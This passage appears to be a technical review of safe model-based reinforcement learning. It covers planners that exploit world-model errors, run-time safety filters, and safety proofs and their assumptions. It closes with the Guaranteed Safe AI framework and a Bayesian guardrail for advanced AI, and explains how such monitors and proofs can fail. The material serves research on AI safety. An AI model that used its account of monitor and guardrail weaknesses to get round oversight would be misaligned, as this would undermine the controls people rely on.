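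The model's own outputs were almost useless for predicting which plans would fail. On the door task, the predicted distance to the goal was no better than chance at separating failed plans from successful ones, because the planner had already made that distance small for both.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on this task to an error in the data. The stored positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it did in the images. The model learned from both and had a normal error on held-out data, but it underestimated how far each action would move the agent. The planner then found actions that were too large and worked only in the model. By Wang and colleagues' rule, this is a data failure, although it appeared only during planning.

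The table compares remedies on the door task.

| Remedy | Final plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search at its best round | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Correct the positions and retrain | 82% |

The round-trip check uses a small network to estimate the total action needed to get from one predicted state to the next. The planner penalises a plan if its actual actions add up to a different total, as the oversized actions did. The check needs no corrected data and adds at most about 3 per cent to planning time. On tasks where the planner already worked well, there was no significant gain, and in one case success fell from 67 to 52 per cent. The check would probably not help with a pillar missing from the model state either, because the robot's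 actions would still match its predicted movements.

These experiments measured missed goals rather than safety violations. With replanning and a shorter search, the planner solved 88 per cent of the door problems without the check and 89 per cent with it, because an agent that misses the door can try again. Replanning cannot undo a robot's collision with a person. SafeDreamer's planner also replans and stops after six rounds, which may limit the effect.

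A more powerful search does not always exploit a learned model's errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* reports no evidence that a planner combining gradients with sampling exploits them more than one that uses sampling alone.

Another remedy is to keep the search close to familiar behaviour. The planner in *Back on Track* samples around the action that an existing policy proposes, which reduces exploitation of the model but does not eliminate it. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, argues that staying near the data gives up any improvement that lies beyond it. Its alternative is to stage failures offline, have an expert label them, and keep refitting the model to the states that the planner reaches. This gives the model data where selection matters most, but online refitting requires the car to reach those states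 first.

The cost simulation lemma behind CAP, the method of Ma and colleagues, gives a bound that covers every policy, so it still applies to the one the planner picks. This works only if the designer can find a usable upper limit on the model's error.

### Conditions that change after training

A model that is accurate at the end of training can become inaccurate when conditions change, such as when a floor gets wet. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe, a filter developed by Seo and colleagues, failed to prevent a crash. The networks in its ensemble disagreed no more on the patch than elsewhere, and their disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the collision, presumably because they had all learned the old speed.

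Cao and Bansal use the model's observed errors instead. After each step, their filter compares the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the new camera image. It then judges the next action by the lowest safety value of any state within a certain radius of the prediction. The radius is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the errors so far, up to a fixed maximum, and αₜ changes after each step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + 0.05 · (0.2 − errₜ)

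Here errₜ is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 otherwise. An error outside the radius lowers α by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and an error inside it raises α by 0.01. These changes balance when one error in five falls outside the radius. On the slippery patch, the errors rose, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal also tested a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best alternative. In a simulated task under changed conditions, UNISafe had fewer failures than their filter but often stalled before finishing.

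Their guarantee limits how often the model's error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot has an accident. With the simulated arm's settings and a 100-step episode, the error could exceed the radius in up to 47 per cent of steps without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that new episodes resemble the calibration data, which may not hold when conditions change. Cao and Bansal describe the method as reactive, and it can respond too late if the first large error is the accident itself. A hazard missing from both the predicted and the inferred state produces no error.

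Retraining on recent data is a more lasting remedy, but a run-time filter can corrupt that data. Suppose the policy proposes driving at a pillar, the filter brakes instead, and the log records the proposed action with the safe stop that followed. A model trained on this log would learn that driving at pillars is safe. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the proposed action from the executed one, which is the one to use when training a model of the robot's physics. They also warn that an update can erase earlier knowledge, and they found little evidence on whether robots remain safe after repeated updates.

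### Why an imperfect model can still help

A model with all of these faults may still prevent most of the accidents that a model-free agent would have while learning what is dangerous. If the model-free agent would take 100 dangerous actions and an imperfect model detects 90 of them in time, 10 accidents remain. For example, CAP broke the cost limit on HalfCheetah far less often than PPO-Lagrangian did.

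Even a badly biased model can improve decisions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* includes a test on 200 difficult driving scenes in which two policies proposed different paths and only one path succeeded. Using Vista's predictions to choose between the paths raised the driving score to 0.637, although Vista had missed 91 of 100 crashes. Using predictions from the model trained on accidents raised the score to 0.783, and always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959.

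The argument for relying on a learned model is strongest when the model is only a filter, checking actions that another program proposes. A policy trained without the filter has not learned to exploit its mistakes, so the filter's error rate on that policy's proposals should be closer to the average. A planner that uses the model to examine thousands of candidates loses this advantage. Filters can also do harm, as the original latent filter did in Seo and colleagues' block-pulling task.

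Having fewer accidents than a model-free agent may still not be safe enough, as CAP's frequent skids in Car-Racing showed.

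## What a proof of safety has to assume

An imperfect model can prevent most accidents, but the owner of a driverless car may want proof in advance that accidents will be rare. Most proofs for learned models have the same structure:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics f* belong to a set F of dynamics that fit the model's stated uncertainty.
2. The policy's expected cost is at most b for every f in F.
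3. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected cost is at most b in the real environment.

For example, suppose the model gives a braking distance of 30 to 70 cm, and the robot always starts to brake 100 cm before an obstacle. It then stops in time for any braking distance in that range. Step 3 follows by logic alone, and a computer can check step 2, but step 1 is a claim about the world. If a wet floor increases the braking distance to 120 cm, the robot hits the obstacle even though the calculation in step 2 was correct. The theorems behind SMBPO and CAP have the same structure.

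Step 2 alone gives a guarantee only about the model. Steps 1 and 2 together give a probabilistic guarantee about the world, if step 1's assumptions hold. A violation rate measured in tests is neither of these guarantees.

| Kind of claim | Example | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee about the model | The robot stops in time for every braking distance the model allows | The model is wrong |
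| Guarantee about the world, under assumptions | If the model's range is right with probability 99%, the robot stops in time with probability at least 99% | An assumption is false |
| Measured violation rate | No collision in 300 test episodes, so the rate is probably below 1% | Conditions differ from the test |

A measured rate needs no theory of the dynamics, but people have to run the risky episodes first to get it.

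### Staying where recovery is possible

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines safety as the ability to return to a goal state, such as a pendulum standing upright. The method searches for a region of attraction, a set of states from which the policy always reaches the goal without leaving the set.

To find one, they use a Lyapunov function v, which is 0 at the goal and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If every step lowers v from every state where v is at most c, those states form a region of attraction. With a learned model, the next value of v is uncertain, but it is at most

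v(μ) + L · β · σ

where μ is the predicted next state, σ is the model's standard deviation, β sets the width of the range, and L limits how fast v can change. The computer checks a grid of states and adds a margin for the states in between.

Suppose v is now 5, its predicted next value is 4.2, and the margin is 0.3, so the worst case must stay below 4.7. With L = 1, β = 2 and σ = 0.2, the worst case is 4.6 and the state passes. With σ = 0.3, it is 4.8 and the state fails, although the prediction has not changed. The agent therefore tries the most uncertain actions whose worst outcome is still inside the region. This reduces σ, so the region can grow.

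In a simulated test, the prior model of the pendulum had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the region had grown and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. But Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 because the value from their theory was too cautious. With this setting the range is reliable for each state separately, but the theorem requires it to hold for all states at once. If 100 independent ranges each had a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only 0.6 per cent. Errors in neighbouring states are not independent, so the real chance is higher, but it can no longer be derived from the proof.

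The size of the grid is another obstacle. At 100 points per variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 10,000 points, and a drone with twelve needs 10²⁴.

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) avoid the grid by planning a way back to a known safe region before each action, much like the later predictive safety filter. They assume a backup controller that can keep the system inside that region. For each step of a plan, they calculate an ellipsoid that contains every state the model allows. All the ellipsoids must meet the constraints, and the last must lie inside the safe region. The proof is by induction, since the system starts in the safe region and at every later step has either a new plan for returning or the rest of an old one.

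Each ellipsoid is the starting point for the next, so uncertainty builds up along the plan. In Koller and colleagues' pendulum test, a one-step plan could explore only slightly beyond the safe region. Four steps worked best, and at five the last ellipsoid was so large that the search became too cautious. Koller and colleagues set β to 2, and concede that a suitable safe region and controller are hard to find for systems in general.

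### The assumptions behind ActSafe

As, Sukhija and colleagues extended this reasoning to expected cost in a CMDP. Their theorem for ActSafe rests on five conditions.

| Condition | In plain words | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth dynamics and cost | A small change in state or action has a limited effect on the next state and the cost | A collision stops the robot abruptly, or the cost jumps from 0 to 1 |
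| Gaussian noise | Random disturbances follow a bell curve, with the same spread everywhere | The floor has a few slippery patches |
| Bounded RKHS norm | The dynamics are no more complicated than a known number B allows | Nobody knows B |
| Calibrated model | The true dynamics stay within β standard deviations of the prediction, everywhere and throughout training | The networks agree on a wrong prediction |
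| Initial safe policy | The designer has at least one policy that meets the cost limit | The policy was safe only in a simulator |

The smoothness condition already excludes the usual Safety Gym cost, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard.

The RKHS norm needs more explanation. A Gaussian process uses a kernel, a formula for how similar the dynamics should be at two nearby points. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) contains the functions that one can build by adding up weighted copies of the kernel. A function's norm measures its complexity, and it is larger for functions that vary more sharply. If the norm is at most B, a Gaussian process is calibrated with

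β = B + 4s · √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where s is the size of the measurement noise and γ measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics. With s = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, β is 2.6 if B is 1, but 11.6 if B is 10. The safety of the robot therefore depends directly on a number that the designer has to supply.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examine the same assumption in SafeOpt, a family of methods for safely tuning a controller's settings. They know of no way to derive B from the kind of knowledge engineers have. In their experiments, setting B too low led to significant safety violations, as did using fixed values of β such as 2. If B is very high, the uncertainty ranges can become so wide that no new setting qualifies as safe and exploration stops, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points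 out.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. Fiedler and colleagues prefer to base safety on two quantities with a physical meaning, the largest possible measurement error and the steepest possible slope. Suppose a tested setting scores 5, the minimum safe score is 3, the error is at most 0.5, and the score can change by at most 2 per unit. Every setting within (5 − 0.5 − 3) / 2 = 0.75 units of the tested one is then safe. An engineer can judge whether these two limits are plausible, which is an advantage over B, though the limits can still be wrong.

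The meaning of 1 − δ also varies. With a bound on the norm, the guarantee covers every function that satisfies the bound. In *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels* (2020), the probability is over dynamics drawn at random from the Gaussian process, so it applies to a real robot only if that distribution fairly describes the robot's possible dynamics.

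### How ActSafe's safe set grows

ActSafe starts with the policies already known to be safe. For each one, it calculates P(π), the highest expected cost under any plausible dynamics. A new policy π′ joins the safe set if some policy π in the set satisfies

P(π) + D(π, π′) ≤ b

where D is an upper limit on how much the costs of the two policies can differ. Suppose b is 25, P(π) is 18 and D is 9. The total is 27, so π′ has to wait. If more data bring P(π) down to 14, the total is 23 and π′ joins. This is why ActSafe explores uncertain states before it maximises reward.

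The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy ActSafe runs has an expected cost of at most b. This limits the average cost, so single episodes may still exceed b. The theorem also guarantees that, after enough episodes, ActSafe finds a policy whose return is close to the best in the part of the safe set it can reach.

The numbers are far from practical. D contains a term that grows with the square of the episode length T. For T = 1,000 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, D stays below 5 only if the two policies' actions shift the next state by less than five millionths of the noise's standard deviation at each step. The number of episodes in the second part grows at least as fast as T⁶, so doubling the episode length requires at least 64 times as many episodes.

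The test that As, Sukhija and colleagues use is therefore simpler. It accepts any policy whose highest plausible cost is at most b. The safety guarantee still holds, because it follows directly from the three steps at the start of this section. However, their justification for the test, that the new set is a subset of the old one, is not generally true, because a policy unlike any earlier one can pass the new test.

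They tested this version with Gaussian processes on a pendulum with a speed limit and on a cart that had to stay near the centre of its track. ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration on either task. A version that used only the average model was unsafe, as was an exploration method with no constraints, though both later earned more reward. Even here, the program only approximated the worst case, using the highest cost among a set of randomly sampled trajectories. It added a large penalty if this cost exceeded the limit.

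### What changes with a neural network

As, Sukhija and colleagues handled camera images by replacing the Gaussian process with an ensemble of recurrent world models like those in the Dreamer agents. This replacement changes almost every part of the proof.

| Part of the proof | Theory | Camera version |
|---|---|---|
| Range of plausible dynamics | Calculated from B, the noise and the data | Disagreement between networks, times a weight set by hand |
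| Worst case | Highest expected cost in that range | Predicted cost plus a penalty for disagreement |
| Safe start | A policy that meets the limit | 200,000 steps of data collection with no limit |
| State | Fully visible | Inferred from images |
| Policy search | Exact | A barrier method whose own proof needs unbiased estimates, which the agent lacks |

The 200,000 steps are only 4 per cent of training, but they amount to 200 full episodes in which the robot is allowed to hit anything. ActSafe's results after that were good. On three tasks with sparse rewards, for example, it exceeded the cost limit only once. But this violation rate was measured in experiments, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

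As, Sukhija and colleagues note that the theory extends to any calibrated model and that methods exist to recalibrate neural networks. These methods adjust a network until its ranges are right often enough on held-out data, but the theorem assumes the ranges are right for every state and action at once, including those no one has tried.

Later methods with proofs have similar gaps. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee holds only if at least one of their sampled models is close to the truth. Suppose B is 2, and a random draw has a 5 per cent chance per state variable of lying close enough to the prior prediction. For 95 per cent confidence, their formula then requires about 65,000 samples with two state variables and 1.4 billion with four. In practice, they obtained safe policies with far fewer samples.

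*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy that comes from recordings or a simulator. Before each action, its method, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. With a limit of 25 and a cost so far of 12, the action goes ahead if the forecast is 9, but the cautious policy takes over if it is 14. After each accepted action, the cautious policy can therefore still finish the episode within the limit.

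The forecast is pessimistic because it includes a penalty for model uncertainty, which is the uncertainty multiplied by a weight. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1, β = 2 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the weight in the theorem is about 5,900, so a model uncertainty of 0.001 adds 5.9 to the cost of a step. Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER was safer and earned more reward than other methods, both in simulation and on a real robot, but they used neural networks in those experiments.

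### Zero violation in small problems

The theory is more complete for CMDPs with a finite number of states and actions. Its measure of learning is regret, the total reward lost over K episodes compared with the best policy that meets the cost limit. The regret of earlier algorithms grew with √K, but so did their violations of that limit.

Tao Liu, Ruida Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, prove two better results. If the agent knows a policy whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below the limit b, it can keep every episode's policy within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, and regret grows only with √K. If the agent knows c₀ but not the policy, its total violation stays below a constant, however long it learns.

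In the first case, the agent repeats the known policy until that policy's pessimistic cost falls below (b + c₀)/2. It then chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most b. For example, on a grid with 64 cells and four actions, with episodes of 20 steps, b = 2, c₀ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the agent repeats the known policy for more than 100 billion episodes under the published formulas. Like CAP's theorem for small gridworlds, the result shows that safe learning is possible in principle but doesn't give a practical schedule.

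*DOPE* (2021) also runs a safe baseline policy for the first episodes. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends the guarantee of zero violations to larger problems with a linear structure. Its agent has to use the safe policy only a logarithmic number of times.

The margin b − c₀ also matters because the main term of the regret bound is proportional to 1/(b − c₀). With b = 2, that term is ten times larger for a starting policy with a cost of 1.9 than for one with a cost of 1. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) addresses this by learning a baseline with a larger margin while keeping every episode within the limit.

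A bound on total violation can still allow many unsafe episodes. Tao Liu and colleagues add up each episode's expected cost minus the limit b, so a very safe episode can cancel out a dangerous one. If b = 2 and the policies' expected costs alternate between 0 and 4, the total violation is zero, although half the episodes exceed the limit by 2. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls this a soft violation and warns that it can be zero while the hard violation, which counts only the excesses, grows with every episode. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) uses an even stricter constraint, under which a low cost at one step cannot make up for an excess at another, but it allows violations during exploration.

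### Why learning needs a safe start

An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot guarantee that even its first action is safe. Suppose a robot is at position 1 and must stay within 2 of the origin. Its next position is a × position + b × action, where a and b are unknown constants (b here is not the cost limit). If a is 3, doing nothing takes the robot to 3, which is outside the limit, and any other action also takes it too far for some values of a and b. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) makes this point for linear systems and assumes that a and b lie within known ranges.

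A safe first action isn't enough either, because it may reveal nothing about whether other actions are safe. Suppose the wheeled robot can safely stand still at a fork where one corridor ends in a staircase, but can't tell from there which one. However long it waits, it can't guarantee that either corridor is safe. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves more generally that if perfect knowledge of the initial safe actions doesn't establish that any other action is safe, a learner that must always stay safe can never try any action outside the initial set. Its regret then grows with every round.

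The agent therefore needs safe initial behaviour and an assumption that connects what it learns from that behaviour to actions it has not tried. Smoothness and the RKHS bound provide that connection. The initial behaviour can come from human demonstrations, a simulator or an engineer's controller, but each of these requires its own assumptions.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying this kind of reasoning to powerful AI systems in general. Their framework has three parts:

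- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Other people can audit the proof.

In a robot's CMDP, these correspond to the set of plausible dynamics, the cost function with its limit, and the check in step 2. The argument for the proposal is that testers can try only a tiny share of the situations an advanced AI might meet, whereas a proof covers every situation the model describes.

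Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof gives strong guarantees about symbols but only weaker, empirical estimates about the physical world. Many of the threats that matter most are also too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require modelling what it does in a human body.

Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be complete. It can give ranges where knowledge is poor, and experts can inspect an explicit model more easily than a policy network. A monitor can also compare predictions with observations and hand control to a backup system when the two don't match. These replies are good for a bridge or a power grid, where engineers already rely on tested models, but weaker for a model learned from data. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may have explicit conditions of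 validity, while a learned simulator depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. The monitor may also react too late, as Cao and Bansal's filter can.

A proof also assumes that the specification covers the relevant harms. A verifier could prove that a robot never exceeds its cost limit even though the cost function ignores falls on stairs, and harm to people in general is much harder to define than a fall. One answer is to restrict the AI to tasks with a short list of dangers, such as keeping a power grid's voltage and frequency within limits. This is a sensible start, but it excludes the general-purpose systems for which people most want guarantees.

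### A Bayesian bound on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that considers many theories of the world and rejects an action if a plausible theory predicts harm. One of their bounds works as follows:

1. Give every theory τ a prior probability P(τ). One of the theories, τ*, is true.
2. Update these probabilities with the data Z. Because τ* generates the data, the average of 1/P(τ*|Z) over all possible data is at most 1/P(τ*).
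3. By a standard inequality for such sequences, P(τ*|Z) never falls below δ · P(τ*), with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. For an action x, the product P(τ*|Z) · P(harm | x, τ*) is at most the largest such product for any theory. Dividing by the lower limit from step 3 gives

P(harm | x, τ*) ≤ max over τ of [P(τ|Z) · P(harm | x, τ)] / (δ · P(τ*))

Suppose the true theory had a prior of 1 per cent and δ is 0.05, so the denominator is 0.0005. To guarantee that an action has at most a 1 per cent risk of harm, the largest product must be at most 0.000005. If a theory predicts certain harm, the guardrail therefore blocks the action until that theory's probability falls to 1 in 200,000. If the true theory is one of a million equally likely ones, that threshold is 1 in 2 billion, and the guardrail may block almost everything.

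The bound requires the true theory to be on the list, with a prior that is not too small, but it does not require smoothness or Gaussian noise. Nobody knows P(τ*), just as nobody knows B. A longer list is more likely to include the truth, but it also lowers the average prior and makes the most alarming theory harder to find. A neural network could approximate the search, but it might miss that theory, and the bound would then fail. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues present the step from these results to a practical guardrail as an open problem. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop AI that could serve as a guardrail.

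The robot-learning methods of 2026 are much narrower. SOOPER and SBSRL (Vignola and colleagues) each combine a learned model, a cost limit and a check against plausible dynamics, but only for one robot and one task at a time, with a hand-written cost function. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues still listed as future research the measurements needed to connect a model's behaviour to safety in actual operation.
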